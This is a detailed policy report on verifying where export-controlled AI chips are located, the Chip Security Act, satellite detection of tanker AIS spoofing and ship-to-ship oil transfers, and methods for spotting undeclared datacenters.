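Developers have already run a prototype on Nvidia's H100, an export-controlled chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Transformer adds that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks. Neither account reports an error rate or an attempt to deceive the system. The prototype shows that an existing chip can sign a challenge and answer in time without new hardware, but not how many compliant chips would fail the check across thousands of datacenters.

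Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version, an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The update uses the chip's confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it estimates location from the communication delay to servers that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia planned to introduce it on its Blackwell chips.

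In December 2025, Nvidia announced software of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it markets as a tool for monitoring chip performance across a customer's datacenters. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Fleet monitoring at least gives an honest operator a reason to leave the software on, much as collision avoidance gives a crew a reason to leave AIS on. But customers choose whether to install it, and Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that it runs under the operator's control, so the operator can also disable or remove it.

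Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, published their design in November 2026. They start from the slack problem, which arises because a reply in the usual scheme passes through the owner's computer and then the public internet, and both add delays that vary. Their design puts a 5G radio, the signing circuitry and a control that can stop the chip inside the chip's package. Each approved datacenter would have a small private 5G cell, run by a licensed phone carrier and not by the chip's owner, and the cell's base station would act as the landmark. A regulator, or someone working for it, would send challenges at random moments.

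To measure slack, they apply the distance formula to the spread in honest replies:

hidden distance = speed in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

The time limit is set so that 99.9% of honest replies pass. In a simulation with the settings that most public 5G networks use, the fastest honest reply took 17.11 milliseconds and the limit was 56.40 milliseconds. The difference would let a cheat hide about 3,900 km of fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. With a low-latency type of 5G designed for uses such as remote surgery and factory control, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds and the limit was 5.72 milliseconds, which would let a cheat hide about 260 km.

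They then simulated a chip in a forbidden region whose owner relays its replies by fibre to an approved cell. They tested each setting in 20 simulated cells, with 1,000 checks per cell.

| Length of the relay | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G | Replies rejected, low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
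| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G does badly because a device has to wait up to 10 milliseconds for its turn to transmit, and a relayed reply often goes out in the same turn as an honest one. Putting the simulated regulator 1,000 km of fibre away from the cell's core network did little harm. It raised the time limit by about 10 milliseconds but hardly changed the spread in honest replies, so the regulator only had to add the known delay. The carrier's settings matter much more. Lengthening the time slots from a quarter of a millisecond to 1 millisecond increased the hidden distance from 260 to 973 km.

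About one honest reply in a thousand misses the time limit by chance. PowerCATS, an earlier design by other researchers that times signals over the power line, erases a chip's key after a single failure, so the chip can't start again. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to their low-latency results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. They propose short permits to compute, called leases. A chip that misses one check pauses when its lease runs out and resumes after the next pass. The regulator investigates only if the chip misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks.

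This rule flagged no honest chips and every chip with a 100 km relay, typically after a few hundred checks. It caught 14 of the 20 chips with a 50 km relay. One late reply is about as weak a signal as one AIS gap, but a run of late replies is real evidence.

All of these numbers come from software. Nobody has built the chip package, and the simulation had one chip in each cell and no other traffic, whereas a large site would have thousands of chips. The simulator also lacked two of the features that make low-latency 5G fast, so real delays could be shorter or longer. The step that compares the chip's reported cell with the carrier's records exists only as a specification, and the alarm rule was tested on the same data used to set its time limits. The paper also leaves open how a regulator would measure honest delays at a site without the chip's owner interfering. This seems the hardest of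 these problems, because an owner who inflates the delays during calibration gets a looser limit from then on.

### Costs

The version that uses ordinary internet landmarks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development, meaning changes to the low-level software on the chip, would cost under 1 million dollars, and that a network of landmarks would cost 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year. The second estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Transformer reports that it is based on 100 to 500 servers at about 25,000 dollars a year each. Renting cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, could lower the annual cost.

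For comparison, Rajaraman and colleagues cite an October 2026 indictment that alleges the smuggling of more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. At the highest estimate, a year of landmarks would cost about 4% of that amount. But the estimates leave out the registry and the investigators, which are probably the scarcer resource. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would fully close the agency's resource gap. A system that sends BIS thousands of unexplained silences a month would not help much unless somebody had time to investigate them.

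The schedule is more disputed than the price. Critics say that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Petrie replies that the key is already in the chip, so only the software needs to change. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the work could take as little as six months.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a bipartisan House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out what the Commerce Department would have to do.

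Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled AI chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. These destinations include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commerce would first report to Congress after 210 days and propose rules after 270.

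The amendment accepts timed replies to a landmark, but Commerce could instead choose periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, or another method it trusts. The signed statements resemble price-cap attestations but have stricter conditions. An American company that signs one must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

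Commerce could therefore carry out the law without timing any chips. Rehman (2026) noticed this in the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described layperson. He also objected that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which gives a cheat time to prepare. Both objections apply to the June text too. The wording also softened between the two versions. The March text required Commerce to act "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text required it to act only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own earlier report to Congress.

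The amendment also says that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to a chip for location checks. The H100 approach fits within those limits, but the 5G design doesn't, because it needs a radio in the chip's package and stops the chip when its lease runs out. Starting in the second year, Commerce would review the mechanisms annually and could then require stronger ones. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions. On a plain reading, the requirement wouldn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays where it is, because it applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip.

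The bill was one of three chip measures that lawmakers considered for the final defense package. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one needed. The best known of the three would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A senior House Republican released the text of the package on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the package would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Negotiators may have changed the June wording. Commerce has no duty to require location checks until the package becomes law.

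### The dispute over tracking

The chip industry mainly objects that nobody has shown tracking works. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, and other trade bodies asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. In March 2026 the association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replied that the trade groups want proof at global scale before any deployment, but that only deployment could provide that proof.

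"Untested" is mostly fair, since the public evidence consists of a rudimentary prototype, simulations, and a product that customers may decline to install. But "infeasible" is much harder to defend, because Nvidia has built software that does a version of the job.

Representative Foster says Nvidia privately agreed that it could provide technical safeguards. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026 and summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when such safeguards came up, but never put anything in writing. He also said he hadn't asked the company why it doesn't adopt such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only public witness to these conversations, so his account is weaker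 evidence than Nvidia's own software.

Nvidia has become more willing to acknowledge chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with the export rules.

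Critics also object on privacy and security grounds, comparing tracking to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have built a backdoor into encrypted communications. Supporters reply that a timed answer reveals only a rough location, and that phones already allow far more, including remote disabling after a theft. The comparison seems exaggerated for the timing check, which needs no access to the customer's data. It applies better to later additions, because a chip that accepts instructions from an outside server gives attackers another target. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it designs stronger mechanisms, and to examine whether a method would introduce new vulnerabilities.

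That may not reassure foreign customers. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20, a chip sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking and cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia answered that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. It worries that buyers abroad will treat a tracked chip as compromised and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although in 2025 Transformer judged those suppliers to be far behind in quality and scale. Tracking could also work in Nvidia's favour. The amendment calls on Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism, which would give buyers in countries such as Malaysia a reason to accept one.

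CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft it reviewed did not specify how to verify location if somebody compromised the chip's trusted hardware, or what penalties would follow if a user faked the signals. The June amendment partly addresses these gaps by letting Commerce require companies to report chips whose checks fail, along with any sign of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of American export control law. The amendment does not set a number of days for repairs, so a smuggler could pass off a missing chip as a broken one for as long as Commerce's final rule allows.

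## Satellite images of false positions and hidden oil transfers

A crew that silences or falsifies its AIS signal can't easily hide a 250-metre steel hull from a satellite. Analysts therefore compare satellite images with AIS messages from the same place and time, and look for anything that appears in only one of them. Much of this work uses free images from two European satellite missions. Sentinel-1 carries radar (SAR), while Sentinel-2 takes colour photographs and needs daylight and a clear sky. Companies sell sharper and more frequent images.

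### Matching an image with AIS

Water reflects little radar energy back to the satellite and a steel ship reflects a lot, so a ship appears as a bright spot on a dark background. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a global study of ship traffic from 2017 to 2021, used a standard test to find these spots. For each pixel, a program measures the average brightness of the surrounding water and how much it varies. It marks the pixel as a possible ship if

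pixel brightness > average + n × standard deviation

The researchers set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year. A neural network then discarded false detections and estimated each ship's length. The method found more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long, but a smaller share where ships were within a kilometre of each other. At most about 2% of its detections were false.

The next step is to work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed. A tanker sailing at 12 knots covers six nautical miles in half an hour, so its last AIS message may place it well away from its bright spot. The simplest fix is to extend the ship's last speed and course to the time of the image. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) got much better results from probability maps, which use past AIS data to show where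 a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes or hours after a message. The global study used 1,296 such maps, covering six ship types, six speeds and 36 time intervals.

The program then scores every possible pairing of a signal with a spot:

score = p × D × L

Here p is the probability that the ship was at that spot, D is the chance that the radar would have detected it, and L measures how well the ship's known length fits the length in the image. L prevents the program from pairing a supertanker's signal with a fishing boat. The program accepts the best pair, removes it and repeats. Skylight, a monitoring platform described in *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023), uses a simpler rule, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between spots and signals.

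A pair counts as a match only if its score passes a threshold. A strict threshold leaves some broadcasting ships unmatched, while a loose one matches some silent ships to other ships' signals. The global study estimated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have been visible in its images, then used the threshold that produced 17 million matches, so its count of silent ships depends partly on that estimate.

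Each mismatch is either a ship in the image with no matching AIS signal or a reported position where the image shows no ship. Kroodsma and colleagues applied the method to 24 radar images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. The images showed 493 ships, 102 of which had no matching AIS signal. The radar also missed about a quarter of the ships that were broadcasting, but 97% of the missed ships were less than 60 metres long. A fishing boat may therefore be missing from the image because it is too small to detect, but that is not a plausible explanation for a missing tanker.

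A ship with no AIS signal may be doing nothing wrong, because international rules don't require small ships or fishing vessels to broadcast one. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) therefore proposes first estimating a ship's type and tonnage from the radar image, to establish whether it should have been broadcasting.

The same comparison works for whole ports. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimated port trade from radar images and compared the results with AIS estimates. At Russia's western ports, the AIS estimate fell by about half after February 2022, while the radar estimate rose by 7%. The gap widened most at the Kavkaz oil terminal, an anchorage in the Kerch Strait where ships transfer cargo. An analyst using AIS alone would have overestimated how much Russian trade had shifted east. Where ships kept broadcasting, AIS estimates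 were close to official statistics and radar estimates were no more accurate.

### Identifying the tanker

The global study estimated ship lengths from Sentinel-1 images with a typical error of 22 metres. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 250-metre tanker from a 330-metre supertanker, but not to distinguish two tankers of the same class.

Sharper colour images show the deckhouse, cranes and pipes, which analysts compare with older pictures of known ships. TankerTrackers.com has photographed thousands of tankers and built a visual search engine from the photographs, according to Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*. Paint is a less reliable clue than deck layout. After the United States sanctioned the supertanker Tasca in December 2024, its AIS signal stopped and its deck changed from red to green in the South China Sea. Analysts at SynMax, a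 satellite-tracking company, still recognised the ship by the unchanged positions of its deckhouses, derricks and pipes, according to two of its staff in gCaptain.

Shadows add the third dimension. If the time of the image is known, so is the sun's angle above the horizon, and

height = shadow length × tan(sun's angle)

The length of a ship's shadow and the angle of the sun give the height of its funnel or mast, and how high the hull sits in the water. An empty supertanker floats ten metres or more higher than a full one. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, ten extra metres of hull lengthen the shadow by about 12 metres, which is roughly one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image but 24 in a commercial image with half-metre pixels. A sharp enough image can therefore suggest whether a tanker is loaded. In 2025 the Meru, which had loaded Russian Arctic oil near Murmansk, appeared off the Omani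 port of Duqm with no cargo. TankerTrackers.com, which combines satellite images with AIS and photographs from shore, confirmed that the ship was there and empty, according to gCaptain.

### Four tankers in the Black Sea

In early 2023 four tankers broadcast false positions in the western Black Sea, some of them for weeks. Global Fishing Watch (2023), a nonprofit that maps activity at sea, found them with software that looks for large ships that radar repeatedly fails to detect at their reported positions. All four ships were about 180 metres long, so the radar should have picked them up. One of them, the Tivy Gold, did not appear in eleven radar images that covered its reported position. Radar detected it normally before, between and after the periods when it reported false positions.

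The analyst, Bjorn Bergman, then used the shore antennas that received the signals to estimate the ships' real positions. AIS travels by VHF radio, and 99% of the messages an antenna receives come from within 50 nautical miles. An antenna at Kerch was receiving the Tivy Gold and the Ginza while they reported positions about 400 miles to the southwest. This resembles using landmark servers to locate chips, because the receiver's location limits where the sender can be, whatever position the message contains.

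| Tanker | False signals, 2023 | Evidence of its real location | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginza | 18 January to 5 March | Kerch antenna, then an image of a ship closely resembling it at the Russian port of Taman | Unconfirmed; the berth handles sunflower oil |
| Tivy Gold | 18 February to 6 April, with breaks | Kerch antenna, and its own true signal at Taman from 25 to 27 March | Unconfirmed; same kind of berth |
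| Katsuyama | 5 March to 10 April | None for that period; later seen at Taman | 34,500 tonnes of sunflower oil, from Indian port records |
| Loura B | 25 April to 6 May | Antenna at Novorossiysk, a Russian oil port | Probably fuel |

The Kerch antenna went offline in late March, which may be why Bergman couldn't locate the Katsuyama during its false voyage. The Tivy Gold's own signal helped, because its track jumped 400 miles from the Bulgarian coast to the approach to Taman on 25 March and jumped back two days later.

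The evidence of position falsification is strong for all four ships, but the evidence of sanctions evasion is much weaker. Bergman assumed the Ginza had gone to Taman for oil until a map of the port showed that its berth was for food exports. The BBC had reported that Russian occupiers were seizing Ukrainian sunflower crops, which might explain why a crew would hide such a trip. Nobody confirmed where the cargo came from, though.

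### Spotting a ship-to-ship transfer

A tanker that moves its cargo to another ship at sea can hide where the oil came from without visiting a second port. Analysts usually find such meetings by searching AIS data for ships that stay close together and barely move. Under a widely used rule, which Global Fishing Watch developed for fishing boats that meet refrigerated cargo ships, two ships count as having met if they stay within 500 metres of each other for at least two hours, at a median speed below two knots and at least 10 kilometres from a coastal anchorage. Oil transfers take far longer than two hours, so tankers meet the time condition. The rule can also flag a ship taking on fuel or supplies, and it misses transfers inside an anchorage.

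*AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* (2023), a study by Slovenian, Croatian and Polish researchers in the *Journal of Marine Science and Engineering*, uses a looser version with no fixed distance or time. It describes software that displays ships close to each other and filters for the AIS codes that identify tankers. The researchers combined AIS records from Slovenia's maritime authority and an Italian company with free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellite images. They couldn't obtain AIS data from satellites, or data from a separate system in which ships report to their flag state every six hours.

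The tanker New Legend anchored off the Romanian port of Constanța in April 2022 and stayed for months as floating storage. Smaller Russian tankers filled it, and larger ones carried the oil away. The Beks Swan and the VF-5 switched off AIS while alongside it, the Beks Swan for 24 hours. A Sentinel-2 image from 7 May shows both moored to the New Legend. To rule out poor reception, the researchers checked that antennas were receiving signals from other ships nearby and that the area normally had at least 75% coverage. They also tracked one full transfer on 2 July 2022, when the New Legend pumped its cargo into the San Sebastian in 434 minutes.

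Their clearest case of a false position came from Laconian Bay in southern Greece. In September 2023, AIS showed the tanker Turba almost colliding with another ship, the Strea, which slowed down. The Turba then appeared to make a turn that no tanker could make. A Sentinel-1 image taken minutes earlier showed no ship at the Turba's reported position. The Turba was six nautical miles away, transferring oil with the Simba. An optical image from the next day showed that the false signal was continuing. Five days before the near miss, the Simba had loaded off Constanța from a tanker that was itself taking oil from a Russian ship.

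The study also uses antenna range to locate ships. The maximum range in nautical miles is roughly

range = 2.5 × (√antenna height + √ship's antenna height)

with both heights in metres. An antenna 49 metres above the sea can hear a ship's transmitter at 25 metres from about 30 miles away. In March 2023, low antennas near Constanța received signals that reported positions 450 miles away, so those ships were really close to Constanța.

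The study describes only a handful of cases and uses its own images to document only one ship's false position, the Turba's. It gives fixed points and antenna ranges, not continuous true tracks. Its conclusion refers to false positions from the Beks Swan, but the case describes a ship that stopped transmitting. The Turba evidence is still good because radar, an optical image and an impossible turn all support the same finding.

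### Gulf of Oman and Malaysia

Later cases in the Gulf of Oman show that crews changed their methods. Vortexa's analysts first noticed transfers of Russian oil there in February 2024, according to *Advanced spoofing hides Russian oil transfers in Gulf of Oman*, a Lloyd's List investigation republished by a ports association. A sanctioned tanker would pass its crude to an unsanctioned one, which delivered it to India or China. According to Lloyd's List Intelligence, the transfer also meant the sanctioned ship could return to Russia sooner for another load.

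At that stage the ships mostly stopped broadcasting their positions. An image from 13 July 2024 showed a tanker of the Russian state company Sovcomflot transferring oil to a ship called the Oxis. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the tanker could be either the Bratsk or the Belgorod, which had both loaded Urals crude at Novorossiysk and disappeared from tracking weeks before.

In late February 2025, the tanker Prisma broadcast a false position off Duqm during an oil transfer, while its partner, the Rozmarine, switched off its AIS, according to Maritime Optima's *Russian Spoofing in the Gulf of Oman has Become More Advanced*. Someone checking only the Prisma's track would have seen no gap and no ship alongside. A Lloyd's List investigation counted 142 shadow-fleet tankers in the area, many with false positions, and quoted a SynMax analyst who said that the best false tracks "can appear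 completely normal, even to the trained eye". These few reported cases show that evaders adopted new methods, but measuring how quickly the whole fleet did so would require counts over time.

Crews used similar methods off Malaysia, where Lloyd's List Intelligence found more than 50 tankers a month falsifying their positions to hide transfers. SynMax's staff describe one case there in detail, involving liquefied natural gas rather than oil. Between 18 and 23 October 2025, the gas carrier CCH Gas broadcast a position elsewhere in Malaysian waters while it lay beside the Perle, which the United States had sanctioned for links to Sovcomflot. From mid-November to 21 December, images repeatedly showed the CCH Gas at anchor south of Hong Kong, hundreds of kilometres from its reported position.

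The CCH Gas stopped transmitting on 24 December, and two days later a ship called the LNG Soars began broadcasting under the flag of Barbados with a new radio identification number (MMSI). SynMax matched the two by length and deck layout, using its earlier images of the CCH Gas at anchor. The match is probably right, because the LNG Soars appeared within days about 100 kilometres from where the CCH Gas had anchored, and there are far fewer gas carriers than oil tankers at sea.

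SynMax is more careful about the cargo, writing that the evidence is "consistent with" a transfer of sanctioned Russian gas. It gives a date for only one Russian loading by the Perle, in February 2025, eight months before the transfer, so the evidence about position is much stronger than the evidence about the gas.

### The chance that a satellite is overhead

A satellite image captures one moment, so a transfer goes unseen if it starts and ends between two passes. If the start time is unrelated to the satellite's schedule, the chance of at least one image is

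chance = length of transfer ÷ time between images

up to a maximum of 100%. With an image every six days, a one-day transfer is caught about one time in six and a five-day transfer about five times in six. The table applies this to actual transfers. The 24 and 40 hours are the shortest and longest times reported for transfers in the Gulf of Oman in 2026.

| Transfer | Image every 12 days | Every 6 days | Every 3 days | Every day |
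|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Legend to San Sebastian, 7 hours | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Gulf of Oman, 24 hours | 8% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Gulf of Oman, 40 hours | 14% | 28% | 56% | 100% |
| CCH Gas and Perle, 5 days | 42% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

A ship that makes repeated transfers is easier to catch. With an image every six days, the chance of photographing at least one of ten separate one-day transfers is 84%.

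Each Sentinel-1 satellite returns to the same track every 12 days, so an evenly spaced pair passes every six, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's data user guide, *Sentinel-1 Mission*. The current pair is Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) set out how they would take over fully when the agency retired Sentinel-1A on 29 June. Even with two satellites, the mission images Europe every six days but most land only every 12, and it doesn't cover most of the open ocean. From December 2021 until early 2025, only one satellite was working, and some areas had little or no coverage.

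Satellites can also image a place more often than the standard interval, because neighbouring tracks overlap. The eleven radar images in which the Tivy Gold was missing were taken over 34 days, about one every three days, although only Sentinel-1A was working at the time. Sentinel-2 adds a photograph about every five days when the sky is clear, but mainly near coasts and in enclosed seas.

These percentages are probably too high for free radar images. The global study was less likely to detect ships that were close together, and at Sentinel-1's resolution of about 20 metres, two tankers side by side may look like one wide ship. The study's software removed objects that stayed in place across many images, to exclude oil platforms. The filter also removed any ship that anchored for a long time, so a storage tanker like the New Legend could be missing from the data. The calculation also assumes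 that crews don't plan around satellite passes, although ESA publishes the schedule.

### The cargo, the price and the owner

Satellite images of two tankers side by side don't show what cargo is being transferred, so analysts infer it from where a ship loaded, as SynMax did with the Perle, or from port records, which showed that the Katsuyama's cargo was sunflower oil. They usually infer the amount too. MarineLink's *The U.S. is Using Iranian Oil Smuggling Tactics* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, calculates that at least 90 million barrels may have been transferred between ships in the Gulf of Oman between early May and 11 June. This figure is based on the tankers' carrying capacity, so the total would be lower if any ships sailed partly full.

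For the price paid, the ship's owner and whoever ordered the voyage, investigators have to turn to contracts, registries and company records.

Satellite images also can't show whether a transfer is legal. According to Reuters's sources, the US military was guiding tankers out through the Strait of Hormuz with their transponders off, and the tankers then transferred their oil to waiting ships, a technique Iran had long used to evade sanctions. A US defense official denied that Central Command forces were taking part. Reuters counted 17 pairs of tankers side by side on 11 June. In October a single Sentinel-2 image showed 19 transfers near the Omani port of Sohar, which *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) attributed to Gulf producers avoiding the strait. Two tankers side by side off Oman with no signal were a strong lead in 2024, but by mid-2026 they could easily have been carrying legal Gulf oil.

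### Finding ships and naming them

SynMax's staff argue that governments can now find more ships than they can identify, and that the constraint is now attribution. By this they mean establishing which ship did what, and when, confidently enough to support a legal case. Over two years, their platform recorded more than 35 million detections and linked about 11.3 million of them, roughly a third, to specific ships.

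The figures come from SynMax, which sells the service meant to close this gap. Its total probably includes fishing boats and other small craft that don't have to broadcast, so the unidentified two thirds don't measure evasion. The argument still fits evidence from people who don't sell tracking. Global Fishing Watch showed that four tankers were broadcasting false positions but confirmed only one cargo, and Kroodsma and colleagues could only suggest which fleets their 102 silent ships belonged to. The global study estimated that 21% to 30% of ships other than fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, and its radar images showed their approximate size but not their names.

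The claim that detection is solved may be true for customers who can pay for near-daily images, but anyone using only the free radar images would usually miss one-day transfers.

Paying customers can also lose access to satellite images. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that American companies withheld images of the Gulf from April 2026 at the US government's request. To document damage at US bases in the region, the Washington Post had to start from pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and check 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the American company Planet Labs was restoring its Middle East images. Later that month, a Reuters report carried by MarineLink, *Ship-to-Ship Oil Transfers in Gulf of Oman Slow After Recent Vessel Attacks* (2026), said that satellite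 outages and limited ship tracking had left the full volume of Gulf oil exports unknown. On 30 November, Euronews' Hungarian-language report *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) again described images of the war being withheld at Washington's request.

Satellite images provide an independent check on what a tanker's crew reports. However, the government that licenses the satellite company may be able to stop the company from releasing them, and in a compute agreement that government could itself be one of the parties under inspection.

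## Searching for undeclared datacenters

A ship-to-ship transfer can begin and end between two satellite passes, but a datacenter stays in one place for years. Even with frequent cloud, Sentinel-2 would photograph a hidden site dozens of times a year. Recognising the site as a datacenter is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" because the buildings can look generic. The images are far more useful for checking a location that an analyst already has in mind.

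### The signs of a large site

Construction is the easiest stage to follow. It usually takes many months, as workers clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof and install cooling and electrical equipment. Sentinel-2 satellite images, with ten-metre pixels, can show the clearing and the buildings. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt (MW) datacenter in Ajman, and an image from the day before supports the claim. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof is closed can also show where the rows of computer racks will stand. However, a warehouse goes through the same stages, and its loading bays and lack of large cooling units may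 become obvious only near the end.

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat and most large sites have to release it outdoors. Cooling towers appear from above as blocks with a few wide fans, and air-cooled chillers as long boxes with many small ones. Counting the fans takes commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps AI datacenters, estimates a site's capacity from the count, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

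IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit for the building implies almost the same figure. Epoch AI's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates it had for comparison, but it had already tuned its model on some of them.

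The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce an AI agreement, lists hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices among the many ordinary buildings that have chillers.

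Power equipment is the next thing to check. A substation usually looks like a grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames, and backup generators look like a row of plain containers beside the hall. In China and the Gulf, the substation may be indoors, and it may also serve a neighbouring factory. Epoch AI therefore looks for cooling units, generators and a substation together, since warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

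Analysts have already found one breach by counting power equipment. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but pictures taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The analysts knew the address and the permitted number, so they were checking a declared site, which is much easier than finding an undeclared one.

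Heat shows whether a site is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers infrared images promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging company, published an image with 3.5-metre pixels that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining company's large datacenter in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines run hot around the clock on specialised chips, so a thermal image can't easily distinguish them from AI sites. Smelters and steel mills are also hot, but their buildings look different.

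Images reveal less about deliveries and staff. A photograph may show lorries at a gate but not what they carry, and parked cars show only that people are at work. Suppliers' records are more informative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a datacenter needs many specialised components besides chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs data for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared sites need. Staff could tell inspectors much more than images can, which is why most proposals for AI agreements include protection for whistleblowers.

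### The power that 100,000 chips need

An H100, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW) because it also powers processors, memory and fans. The rest of the calculation for a cluster of 100,000 H100s uses Epoch AI's overhead figures.

| What the total includes | Power for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
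| Chips alone | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 128 MW |
| Servers, network and other computing equipment | 145 MW |
| The whole site, with cooling and power losses | 174 to 203 MW |

The usual estimate of 130 to 150 MW therefore covers the computing equipment but not the cooling, and it is a peak figure. In practice, servers average about 80% of their rated power or less, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

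A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW on average, enough to supply about 125,000 American homes. Parshall found around fifty industrial sites in the United States that average at least that much: refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, semiconductor plants and chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine. About half of these sites generate their own power. The cluster would have to pass for one of these sites, and regulators and analysts document all of these industries heavily. Bitcoin mines offer more cover. US officials have identified 137 with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or about 75 MW each.

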